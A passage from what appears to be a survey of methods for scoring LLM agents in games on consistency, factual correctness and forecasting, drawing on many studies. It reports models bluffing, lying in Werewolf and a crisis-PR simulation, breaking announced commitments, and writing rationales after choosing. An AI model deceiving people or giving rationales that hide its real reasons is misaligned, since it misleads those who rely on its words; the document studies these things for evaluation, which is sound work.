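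This spread compares the quality of an agent's actions, reasoning and messages, but doesn't count contradictions between them. An agent that is mediocre at all three could have a spread of 0 while breaking its promises, and one that kept every promise would look inconsistent if it wrote clumsily. Specific conflicts that a judge can point to are better evidence about logical consistency.

### Hard cases

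An agent can be entirely consistent and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Imel and Qi note that an agent that answered 0.5 to everything would pass their test, because each pair of answers would sum to 1. If a fishery agent wrongly believes that the fish stock is 80 tonnes and plans sensibly for that amount, it should get full marks for consistency and lose marks for factual correctness, so that one mistake doesn't count twice. The two qualities may still go together in practice. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91.

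An agent can reasonably change its position when relevant information changes. If the survey gives 60 tonnes in spring and 90 in autumn, an agent that argued for a smaller catch may reasonably argue for a larger one. A judge should therefore compare commitments that rest on the same information. Promises need more care because new information doesn't always release an agent from a promise, whereas the person who received it can. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that, in a simulated workplace, smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them, while larger models dropped promises when anyone said they could.

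Consistency is harder to score when an agent randomizes deliberately. Good poker players vary their play, so two different actions in identical situations may follow from one strategy. The evaluator has to ask for the intended mix beforehand and check it over many decisions, because a single decision provides almost no evidence. If the fishery agent says it will send its patrol boat north on 70% of days, choosing at random, then about 61 to 79 northern trips in 100 days would fit that plan.

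Unless an agent states its mix of actions in advance, it could excuse any mismatch as unpredictability. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 acted as they had publicly signaled 72–75% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so only 50% of the time and described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. Payne leaves open whether this was strategy or temperament. The simulation also sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent accidents. Twice, this turned a less aggressive choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. A checker therefore has to compare the model's words with the action it chose, or the accident will be scored as the model's inconsistency.

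Bluffing is a planned conflict between words and actions. To distinguish it from a slip, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act in *When Agents Lie*. An agent that announces 8 tonnes but lands 12 has bluffed if it planned to land 12. If it planned to land 8, it departed from its plan after the announcement.

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. How often a model departed from its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude's rate was 0% in one game and 62% in another. In the conditions with the most departures, more than 90% of them were already in the model's private plan. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its departures. Agents saw everyone's announcements before acting, so some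 of the unplanned departures may have been sensible responses to what the other players announced.

It seems best to score whether an agent's actions match its private reasoning separately from whether they match its public messages. A bluffer passes only the first test, and the rubric can specify whether the game permits that. Whether the bluff is also a lie falls under factual correctness. Even a very high rate of broken announcements needn't mean that anyone was harmed. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama's agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing an expensive meal and ordering a cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

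The judge also has to work out what the agent meant. In one exchange in *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected, so its action clearly didn't match its statement. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation. An agent that misreads the payoffs like this might be doing what it thinks it promised, in which case its mistake is about the rules of the game.

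### When the rationale isn't the real reason

One objection to scoring rationales is that they may not show what drove the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid, reasoning before each step. They cut the reasoning off at many points and forced the model to choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 752 of the 753 decisions where they could find the place where the text committed to a move, the preference had settled earlier. Much of the rationale therefore came after the model had, in effect, chosen.

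In the same study, however, when Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning copied from a different decision, its choice tended to follow the copied text. This is some evidence that the text influences the action, even if it is a poor record of how the model reached its choice.

Xie and colleagues reply that a mismatch is worth flagging whether or not the rationale is faithful. An agent that declares cooperative intentions and then defects has behaved inconsistently, whatever happened inside the model, and anyone who relied on its words will have predicted the wrong action. The fishery agent's probabilities likewise lose it $0.20 regardless of what it "really" believes. On this view, inconsistency is a fault in the agent's behavior, so a judge can score it without claiming anything about how the model works inside.

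That reply seems right about low scores but is less reassuring about high ones. A model that chooses a move and then writes a justification for it will look perfectly consistent, but the justification may reveal little about why it acted.

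## Factual correctness: whether the agent's claims about the situation are true

A consistency check won't catch an agent that claims all season that the stock is 80 tonnes when it is 60. To catch this error, a checker needs a source other than the agent's statements, such as the game's log.

Factual correctness covers the fishery agent's claims about the current situation ("the stock is 60 tonnes"), the history ("the other fleet took 18 tonnes last season"), the rules ("the limit is 10 tonnes") and the outside world ("cod spawn in spring"). A grader can check claims about the situation and the history against the log, and claims about the rules against the rulebook, but needs a reference work or an expert to check claims about the outside world.

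A claim's tense usually shows whether it is a factual claim or a consequence prediction, but it can mislead. "A fleet that exceeds the limit will lose its license" mentions the future, but if that penalty is in the rulebook, the sentence states a rule already in force. "The other fleet will take 18 tonnes" is a forecast, because it depends on a choice nobody has made yet. Some claims in chess fall in between. If a player claims that a check forces the king onto a particular square, the king hasn't moved yet, but the position already determines whether the claim is true.

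### Checking claims one at a time

The basic procedure is to split the agent's text into separate claims and compare each one with the record. The evaluator then needs two scores:

precision = true claims / checkable claims

recall = decision-relevant facts stated / all decision-relevant facts

Suppose the fishery agent needs five facts to choose a catch: the stock, the limit, its own last catch, the other fleet's last catch and the number of seasons left. Agent A writes only "the limit is 10 tonnes", which is true. Its precision is 1/1, or 100%, and its recall is 1/5, or 20%. Agent B makes eight claims, gets seven right and covers four of the five facts, so its precision is 88% and its recall is 80%. Precision alone would rank A above B.

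An agent that makes no factual claims has a precision of 0/0, so the evaluator has to decide what score to give it. If that score is perfect, as in the promise-keeping formula described earlier, an agent can get full marks for precision by never stating a fact.

*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applied both scores to six models' explanations of chess moves in 325 positions. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, split each commentary into claims and each claim into smaller statements, then checked the statements with chess tools that report, for example, which squares a piece attacks. One claim was that a move centralized the queen, attacked a bishop and prepared to invade along a file. The queen had moved to the center, but it didn't attack the bishop, and a pawn blocked the file. The claim counted as false, although one of its three statements was true. The models hadn't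 chosen the moves they explained, but the method would work equally well on an agent's own rationale.

Precision depends heavily on whether a test counts small statements or claims. Without tools, GPT-5.4 got 78% of its small statements right but only 54% of its claims. Precision figures from two tests are therefore comparable only if both split the text in the same way.

To measure recall, Hebbar and colleagues compared the commentaries with points that experts had made about 125 of the positions. In one position, Black checks with the queen to drive the white king to a square where a rook sacrifice wins White's queen. One commentary praised the check and described several real threats but never mentioned the rook sacrifice, so its recall was zero even though its individual claims were defensible.

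Giving the models chess tools while they wrote made their statements more accurate, but didn't always make them more informative. GPT-5.4's error rate on small statements fell from 22.0% to 9.2%, while its recall stayed at about 44%. Claude Opus 4.7's error rate fell from 20.8% to 13.4%, and its recall rose from 45% to 58%.

A model's precision can depend heavily on how blank answers are scored. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had tools, it used up its tool calls and wrote nothing for 30% of positions. Hebbar and colleagues scored those blanks as zero for both precision and recall, so Gemini's precision fell from 74% to 52%, even though its error rate on small statements improved from 10.0% to 6.7%. If they had excluded the blanks, its precision would have been about 74%.

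Checking every claim takes a lot of work, but rating a commentary as a whole is a poor substitute. Hebbar and colleagues also tried an older method, in which a language model scores each commentary out of five. The scoring model gave at least 4 for relevance to 97% of GPT-5.4's tool-free commentaries, and to the same share of those in which at least half the statements were false.

The claim-level judge also makes mistakes, mostly by accepting false claims. In a sample, four experienced players agreed with 83–94% of its "false" verdicts but only 14–57% of its "true" ones. The sample included only 15 claims that the judge had called true, but the low agreement suggests that the models' real precision was lower than reported.

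### GAMEBOT: telling the agent which facts to state

An evaluator can ask an agent for particular claims instead of extracting whatever claims it makes. *GAMEBOT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight games: Othello, Pong, Surround, checkers, tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Texas Hold'em and a negotiation over how to divide a set of items. It splits each decision into two or three sub-problems. The prompt includes the rules, some strategy and an instruction to answer each sub-problem after a fixed label before choosing a move. A program works out the right answers from the game state and compares them with the model's.

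The table shows the sub-problems for five of the games, with scores on a scale of 0 to 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two strongest models tested.

| Game | What the model must state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Surround (each player steers a growing line and tries not to crash) | The contents of the four neighboring cells | 0.99 |
| | Which moves are open | 0.99 |
| | Whether each move leads to at least 10 free cells | 0.22 |
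| Pong | Which way the ball is moving | 0.99 |
| | Where the ball will reach the paddle | 0.94 |
| Texas Hold'em | The chance of winning with its private cards, from a list in the prompt | 0.83 |
| | The rank of its best five-card hand | 0.57 |
| Negotiation | The value of the opponent's offer | 0.36 |
| | The value of its own offer | 0.54 |
| Connect Four | Its own immediate winning moves | 0.15 |
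| | The opponent's immediate winning moves | 0.02 |

Some of these scores are plain accuracy. Where one answer is much commoner than the others, Lin and colleagues use F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In Othello, for example, the model must state whether it can take a corner. If it rarely can, a model that always answers "no" will have high accuracy but an F1 of 0, because it never identifies an available corner.

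The table also shows that GAMEBOT measures prediction as well as factual correctness. Reading the neighboring cells requires only the current state, but working out where the ball will arrive or whether a path stays open requires looking ahead. In Surround, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the cells almost perfectly but judged the paths poorly.

To compare these intermediate scores with match results, Lin and colleagues had every pair of models play 20 matches of each game. GPT-4o came first on both measures, averaging 0.52 for its intermediate answers and 0.42 for outcomes, which are scored from −1 to 1. Across the 17 models, the two averages correlate at 0.92, so models that got more facts right generally won more. This is partly because stronger models tend to be better at everything.

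The correlation can be much weaker in individual games, and in Texas Hold'em it is only 0.32. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.68 on its intermediate answers but lost chips overall (−0.19), while the original Gemini Pro scored 0.10 and had the third-best result (0.40).

Lin and colleagues examined the logs to explain some of the mismatches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best intermediate score in Pong but an outcome of only 0.12. It correctly predicted where the ball would go but tried to center the paddle exactly, which the game's timing sometimes made impossible, so the paddle wobbled and missed. In poker, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes misidentified two pair as a full house and bet all its chips. Precision counts that error as one false claim among many, even though the model could lose all its chips because of it.

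A later test on Connect Four revealed a flaw in the scoring. DeepSeek-R1 got an F1 of 0.18 and o1-preview got 0.85, yet they tied their series 8–8. DeepSeek-R1 had often left out the labeled answers, and the program counted missing answers as wrong. Its low score was largely due to not following the format, which belongs under compliance. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by reporting missing answers separately.

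### Keeping track of a changing situation

All of GAMEBOT's models date from early 2025 or before. Newer models are very good at reading a state they are given, but they can still lose track of one that changes. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models without tools a grid of about 250 cells, a set of rules and a list of events, and asked for the final grid. With no events, all six copied the grid almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one event, but only 13% after 64.

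That measure is strict, because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid count as wrong. After 16 events, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids had at most five wrong cells, so about 98% or more of the cells in those grids were right. Whether that is good enough depends on the game. Five wrong squares would ruin a chess position but might not matter to a commander with a large map.

Accuracy also depends on how the facts change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models did well when each update replaced a value, as when a new survey replaces the old stock figure. They did much worse when the new value had to be calculated from the old one, as when each season's catch is subtracted from the stock, or when two values swapped places. On those tasks, their accuracy fell to chance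 once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

Claims about the past are even harder to get right when the agent isn't given the history. Pricope (2026), in *RetroChessBench*, showed GPT-6 Astra chess positions and asked how the games could have reached them. Its final answer was wrong in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope picked most of the problems partly because of earlier failures, so these aren't typical error rates. In one mistake, the model treated a fact about one moment as true of the whole game. It declared a game of 45 single moves impossible because a pawn blocked a bishop's path, although the bishop could have passed before the pawn arrived.

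None of these tests involves an opponent, but they suggest that an agent's factual score will depend heavily on the harness. An agent that sees the full state every turn mostly has to read it, while one that sees only a list of events has to reconstruct it. Evaluators should therefore report which of the two the agent was shown and whether it could run code.

### Claims that are hard to mark

Suppose the status report gives a stock of 60 tonnes because the survey ship's sonar was faulty, and the real stock is 45. An agent that writes 60 has a good reason for its false claim, and it would be right only by luck if it misread the figure as 45. It seems best to check each claim against both the true state and what the agent had seen. The factual score should use the true state, since it measures truth, but the evaluator can use the other check to decide whether to fix the agent or its information.

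Hidden information makes this problem common. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so "they have a pair of kings" is a guess, even if it's a sensible one. If the agent gives a probability instead, the evaluator can use the Brier score described earlier, which rewards well-judged uncertainty.

A claim can also go out of date. "The stock is 60 tonnes" may be true in spring but false in autumn, when a new survey gives 90. If a false claim matches an earlier state in the log, the evaluator can label it stale, which points to a memory problem rather than a misreading. *MINDGAMES* traced some agents' mistakes to outdated information about who was still in the game.

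Vague claims are hard to score because there may be nothing to check. Hebbar and colleagues leave unverifiable claims out of precision, which is reasonable, but this lets an agent protect its score by writing that the stock is "fairly healthy". Recall limits this tactic, because "fairly healthy" doesn't state that the stock is 60 tonnes. Reporting the share of claims too vague to check would show this vagueness directly.

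### Errors and lies

In many games an agent has good reasons to state something false. Suppose the fish stock is 60 tonnes and the agent wants the other fleet to fish less. It may write the true figure in its private rationale and send the other fleet a false one.

| Private rationale | Message to the other fleet | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 60 t | 60 t | The agent is right and honest |
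| 60 t | 30 t | The agent is right and lying |
| 30 t | 30 t | The agent is mistaken but honest |
| 30 t | 60 t | The agent is mistaken and trying to lie |

If the evaluator pools private and public claims, both lying agents score 50%, even though one knows the stock and is misleading its rival, and the other has misread the report and accidentally told its rival the truth.

The party game Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly werewolves, depends on lying. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges score agents in the AIWolfDial 2026 competition. Two of the six criteria are whether an agent's statements are consistent and whether its dialogue fits its actions. Both allow lies and contradictions that make strategic sense for the agent's role. For example, when Tanaka and colleagues' own agent plays a human who secretly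 helps the werewolves, its guidelines tell it to claim falsely to be the Seer, a player who can learn other players' teams.

Marking that claim down as a factual error would make little sense. But none of the six criteria checks whether an agent has its facts right. If a Seer announces that an innocent player is a werewolf, it may have misread the night's result, and the public transcript would look the same if an impostor had lied. Tanaka and colleagues' agent generates private thoughts before it speaks, and an evaluator could compare those with the game's log to distinguish a mistake from a lie.

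In a scripted game, the evaluator can also know in advance which lies a character should tell. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) accepts false statements from deceptive suspects and counts a hallucination only when a statement breaks the game's written facts. When a language model played the suspects without extra controls, 57.9% of its 152 hallucinations were false alibis that weren't in the script. These count as errors because they send the player looking for people and places that don't exist in the game.

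*Crisis-Bench* (Lin, Ran and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the records needed for separate scoring. A model handles public relations for a company during a seven-day crisis. Each of the 80 storylines has a dossier of true facts, and the simulation keeps one list of what only the company knows and another of what the public has heard. An internal discovery adds a fact to the company's list, a leak moves a fact to the public's list, and outside reactions can add rumors. Each day the model analyzes the situation in private, sets a goal such as "Deny for now", and issues a public statement.

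However, Crisis-Bench doesn't check the statements against the dossier. Another language model, given only the public record, scores them for "transparency", meaning how clear and honest they seem, so a convincing lie can score well. The formula for public trust includes a "liar's penalty", but its size depends on how strong the public evidence is and how little responsibility the company accepts. A lie therefore incurs almost no penalty if there is no public evidence against it.

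The test's main outcome is a simulated share price that starts at $100. Kimi-K2 had the highest transparency score, 6.6 out of 10, and finished at $46 on average, while GPT-5.1 scored 6.2 and finished at $68. The paper concludes that indiscriminate honesty hurts a company. That may be so, but the scores measure how honest the models seemed, so they can't show which models told the truth. (Two Claude 4.5 models consistently refused the role on ethical grounds and have no scores.)

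An evaluator could score factual correctness in the same simulation by checking the private analysis against what the company knows and the public statement against the dossier. Recall should apply only to the private analysis, because the model needs those facts for its analysis but may be right to leave some of them out of a press release.

Even records of both an agent's private rationale and its public statements can't establish whether a false statement was an honest mistake or a lie. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) asked three open models about hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's card. They also trained simple statistical predictors to read the same facts from the models' internal activity. In four of five cases, the predictors were more accurate than the models' own answers. The predictors had the advantage of learning from examples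 labelled with the right answers, but the result suggests that a model can hold better information than it states. A false private rationale therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the right information, so it is safest to record only which statements were true and whether the private and public ones matched.

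## Consequence prediction: whether the agent foresees what its actions bring about

A checker can look up today's fish stock in the game's log, but must wait until the season closes to learn whether the other fleet took the 18 tonnes the agent forecast. Consequence prediction covers three kinds of forecast, and an agent may be good at one and poor at another.

| What the agent predicts | Fishery example | How a checker finds the right answer |
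|---|---|---|
| The next state, which follows from the rules and everyone's moves | "If we land 8 tonnes and they land 18, the stock falls from 60 to 34 before it regrows" | Applies the rules |
| Another player's reply | "If we land 8, they will land 18" | Waits for the other player to move |
| The long-run result | "If both fleets carry on like this, the fishery will close within three years" | Waits, or plays the game out many times |

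To predict the next state, an agent only needs to read the rules correctly. Another player's reply depends on that player's choice, and the long-run result depends on many choices and often on luck.

### Scoring a forecast

Evaluators usually score a predicted state by exact match, which gives 1 if the predicted facts are exactly the true ones and 0 otherwise. A softer score divides the number of facts that appear in both the predicted and the true state by the number that appear in either. If the true state has 20 facts and the agent predicts 19 of them plus one false fact, the softer score is 19/21, or about 0.90, while the exact-match score is 0.

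Uncertain events need a score that takes confidence into account, such as the Brier score. For a single forecast,

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the agent gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the agent is 90% confident that the other fleet will stay at 10 tonnes, and it doesn't, the score is 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that said 50% scores 0.25. If the other fleet had stayed at 10, the confident agent would have scored 0.01 and the cautious one 0.25 again.

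The squaring matters. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the score an agent can expect for saying *p* works out to

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the agent does best by giving the true chance. A test that scores the plain gap between *p* and *o* rewards overconfidence. If the other fleet stays at 10 tonnes 70% of the time, an agent that says 70% has an average gap of 0.42, while one that says 100% has an average gap of 0.30.

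### How small errors build up

If an agent predicts each step of a game correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it predicts *n* steps in a row correctly with probability *pⁿ*. Over 20 steps, that probability is about 67% for an agent with 98% accuracy per step and 12% for one with 90%.

Real errors often aren't independent. An agent that has misread a rule will make a mistake whenever the rule applies, so some games contain many errors and others contain none. A later event can also correct an error, as when a new survey replaces a wrong stock figure. Both make long forecasts more accurate than the formula predicts. Long forecasts can also be less accurate than it predicts, if later steps are harder to forecast.

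Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) test this well in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. They gave four models the rules of 35 games, including chess and Connect Four, in a formal logic language, and compared their answers with those of a program that interprets the rules exactly. The models are now old. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right.

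| Model | Give the next state | List all legal actions | Give the state after five moves | Choose five legal moves and give the state after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

Llama's next states had an average overlap of 0.82 with the true ones, so many of its failures were near misses.

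When the models had to work out the opening position from the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the state correctly 86.3% of the time after one move and 70.3% after ten. If errors were independent from move to move, its accuracy after ten moves would be only 23%. Some of the difference comes from two small versions of checkers, where Gemini almost never got the state right after any number of moves. Their rules list the white squares in the opening position and then drop them from the state, but the models tended to keep them. When Gemini was shown the current state instead, it predicted the next one perfectly in both games. Newer models also do better than independent errors would predict. In the Grid-Bench test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 95% after one event and 13% after 64, compared with the 4% that independent errors would give.

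Some errors counted as prediction errors were failures of compliance. In the game battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% after one move, 5% after two and 90% after ten. Świechowski and colleagues found that it repeatedly misplaced brackets in this game, although it recognized all the relevant facts. DeepSeek-R1's missing answers in Connect Four were also compliance failures.

Other errors came from assuming that the rules made sense. The rules of a trading game called farmers omit that a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any other kind they hold. The models predicted states as if this had been included. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when asked directly, so it had the knowledge to follow the rules as written, but its predictions followed the rules the designer probably intended.

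Familiar words also helped the models. The researchers replaced terms such as "cell" and "capture" and tested the five-move forecasts again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings (a drop that could be due to chance), 58.3% with numbered placeholders and 52.3% with unrelated English words. The researchers call the overall loss mild, which is fair for Gemini, but GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 38.9% to between 1% and 8%. To test whether an agent can predict from the rules alone, an evaluator should disguise the game or invent a new one.

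### Predicting another player's move

An agent has to infer the other player's next move from that player's past behavior, because the rules don't determine it. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) studied this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each round both players choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the actions match, and the hider wins one if they differ. The language model's opponents were programs, some of which modeled how it was learning, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each opponent move. This let them directly measure (*p* − *q*)², the squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, without the score depending on which move the opponent happened to make.

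GPT-5.4 was good at using information about its opponent and much worse at inferring it. Given the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. In a separate test without the rules, it identified the best action in 36 of 54 decisions, and in 52 when it was told the opponent's true beliefs. But when it had to infer from the history alone what the opponent expected it to do, its average squared error was 0.027, about twice that of always answering 50%.

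Asking for a forecast can also change how an agent plays. When GPT-5.4 had to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before acting, it scored about 9 points more per 50-round match as the hider. With a similar change, an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored about 27 points less as the seeker against a simple opponent, although its two sets of runs also differed in other ways. Evaluators who add a forecast to each turn should therefore run some games without it.

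Another approach is to have the model watch a game instead of playing it. In *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025), a model watches two programs play rock-paper-scissors and guesses which of 19 strategies each is using. The guesses imply probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, which can be compared with the true probabilities. Watching is useful here because a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against every opponent without predicting anything.

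Over 200 rounds, OpenAI's o3 named both players' strategies correctly in 57.5% of rounds when one player always made the same move, and in 41.5% when both mixed their moves in fixed proportions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.5% and 0%, and GPT-4o-mini never got both right. When one player reacted to the other's recent moves, no model exceeded 1%. All three models are old, but this last condition most resembles a real strategic setting.

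Wang and Liu used three measures of error, each of which can miss some errors. Their Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and true chances of wins, draws and losses. In the match between two mixed strategies, the true chances were about 25%, 42% and 33%, so a model that always forecast a third for each would get an excellent score of 0.01. GPT-4o-mini's Brier score stayed low throughout that match, though it hardly changed its forecasts and never identified the players. The second measure, cross-entropy, revealed this failure to learn because it penalizes forecasts that give low probability to common outcomes. The third measure compares expected payoffs. It would show no error if a model forecast certain draws when the truth was half wins and half losses, because both average zero.

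The Brier scores here also aren't on the same scale as the ones above. Adding up the gaps over every outcome turns the fishery agent's 0.81 into 1.62, and the maximum is 2. (The paper treats the maximum as 1, which gives this measure extra weight in its combined score.)

When an agent forecasts an amount, such as tonnes of fish, the evaluator can record both the size and the direction of the error. Direction matters because an agent that expects 10 tonnes and sees 18 will be unprepared in a way that an agent expecting 26 won't, though both miss by 8. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, close to GPT-5.2's 97. But Claude won all its games without a deadline, while GPT-5.2, which tended to underestimate, lost all of its games without one.

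### Forecasting a war

Long-run forecasts about real events are hard to test because a model may have read the answer during training, and telling it to forget what happened doesn't reliably fix this. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) avoids most of this problem by testing five models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after the models' training data ended. The test uses 11 points in time between February 27 and March 6 and 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. At each point, a model saw only news published before then and had to give a probability.

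The score was 1 minus the average absolute gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so higher is better. The models averaged 0.72, and ranged from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This measure rewards overconfidence, as the paper acknowledges, so GPT-5.4 may have come last partly because it was cautious. For comparison, answering 50% every time would score 0.50, and answering 100% every time would score 0.75 if three quarters of the events happened.

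Scores were higher on energy and trade (0.79) than on the spread of the war or on political signals (0.67 each). Li and colleagues conclude that models predict economic effects more reliably than they interpret ambiguous intentions. That is plausible, but the economic questions may have been easier. One was whether attacks on an oil refinery and a tanker could make oil prices volatile.

A good forecast can also score badly if the question has no deadline. The researchers counted an event as not having happened if it hadn't occurred by the time of writing, at least a week later, and they warn that such an event could still occur. The lowest average score, 0.55, came when nine countries were already involved and the models predicted that the war would spread further. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35 there, worse than if it had answered 50% to every question, but its predictions may have been early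 rather than wrong. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by putting a date in the question, such as "Will the other fleet exceed its limit before October 1?"

### Whether looking ahead helps

Many agents now predict the result of each possible action before choosing one, and their developers often credit any improvement to the predictions. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested that explanation in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The game has no opponents, so the test covers only predictions about the environment. At each of 1,590 decisions, a model wrote a note on what it would see after each of four possible actions, then rated the actions with those notes in view. A planning program worked out which action was best.

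The models' own predictions changed their accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.1 percentage points. True descriptions of what would happen raised it by 8.1 to 11.0 points, so the models could use good information. Their own predictions were either wrong or repeated information they already had. Llama-3.1-8B described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, identified most impossible actions, but mainly in cases where they already ranked those actions last. Llama improved by 5.0 points when it was given Qwen's predictions instead of its own.

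Over whole games, however, looking ahead raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as seeing the true results did (88.8%). But when Qwen followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only listed what the agent had last seen at each place, with no prediction, raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions mostly worked as reminders, for example by stopping the agent from searching the same shelves twice. An agent can therefore do better by making forecasts even when most of them are wrong.

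### Forecasts that are hard to score

An agent may make a good move for a reason that turns out to be false. Suppose the fishery agent lands 8 tonnes because it expects the other fleet to land 10 and wants to keep the stock steady. The other fleet lands 18, but 8 tonnes is still the right catch because a larger one would have wiped out the young fish. The agent's forecast of the other fleet's catch was 8 tonnes too low, and it should lose marks for that because the same reasoning could lead it to a bad catch next season.

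Agents also sometimes forecast well and then choose badly. Sobotka and colleagues used statistical predictors to read hidden facts from three open models' internal activity. They calculated that acting optimally on that information would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. An agent that states an accurate forecast and then ignores it should keep its marks for prediction. The poor choice should lower its outcome score, and also its logical consistency score if the choice conflicts with the agent's stated reasons.

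Some forecasts change the outcomes they describe. If the agent warns the other fleet that overfishing will close the fishery, that fleet may cut its catch and make the warning false. Keeping the forecast private helps, but the agent will still act on it. A leader who expects an attack may mobilize and provoke one, making the forecast look better than it was. One remedy is to phrase forecasts as conditionals ("if we both carry on as now") and score them only when the condition holds. Xie and colleagues instead showed the model a recorded match and asked it to predict the next move. The model's answer cannot alter the recording, but this method tests prediction without the pressure of play.

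Forecasts about actions the agent didn't take are the hardest to score. If the agent rejects a 12-tonne catch because "they would retaliate", nobody sees whether they would have. When the environment is a program, the evaluator can go back and try the rejected action, which is impossible in a real war. Chen and Chen replayed each game and carried out all four actions. If the opponent is a language model, the evaluator can rerun the turn many times and compare the forecast with the share of runs in which the opponent retaliates.

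Scoring only the chosen actions also makes an agent look too optimistic, even if its errors are balanced across all actions, because it tends to choose the action with the most favorable forecast. In one ALFWorld decision, Llama was at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. It rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the garbage can, where it already was, at 6.82. After it predicted that going there would reveal the CD, its rating for that useless move rose to 7.47.

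### Does good play prove foresight?

Separate forecasts may sometimes be unnecessary, because an agent's actions can also be evidence of foresight. In a strategic setting, the best action depends on what others will do. An agent that beats many different opponents, each of which calls for a different response, is unlikely to be doing so by luck, and its actions may be better evidence of foresight than anything it writes.

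In most games, an agent's move is only weak evidence of what it predicted. In hide-and-seek, a seeker that thinks its opponent has a 51% chance of choosing the first action makes the same move as one that is 99% sure. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes this point more generally. It models an agent as guessing the opponent's strategy and then finding the best reply to that guess. If two guesses give every available plan the same value, the agent has no reason to prefer one guess to the other, and you can't tell from its move which it made.

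Training can also improve play without producing good forecasts. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves, and its results improved in both roles against an opponent that modeled its learning. They then tested the forecasts of a version trained to write out its reasoning. Its average squared error had fallen from 0.168 to 0.131, but always forecasting 50% would have given an error of only 0.052. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only six short matches and read the forecasts from the model's internal probabilities.

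Good play is stronger evidence of foresight if it continues after the evaluator changes the opponent so that the old best move becomes a bad one. Suppose the fishery agent always lands 8 tonnes and does well against a fleet that overfishes. The evaluator can swap in a fleet that keeps to its limit, show the agent a few seasons of the new fleet's catches, and see whether the agent changes its own catch. If it still lands 8 tonnes when 10 would now be better, its earlier success probably had little to do with foresight.

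## Rubrics and judges: how behaviour becomes a score

If two people mark the fishery agent's logic out of 10, one may give it 2 because the argument is backwards, while the other gives it 6 because the rest of the turn is coherent. Both marks are defensible because nobody has told them what each mark means. A rubric has to define the marks before anyone scores the agent.

### Building a rubric

The evaluator first defines each measure narrowly enough to make clear what it excludes. For logical consistency, the evaluator should use the rubric to instruct the judge to ignore whether the agent's claims are true.

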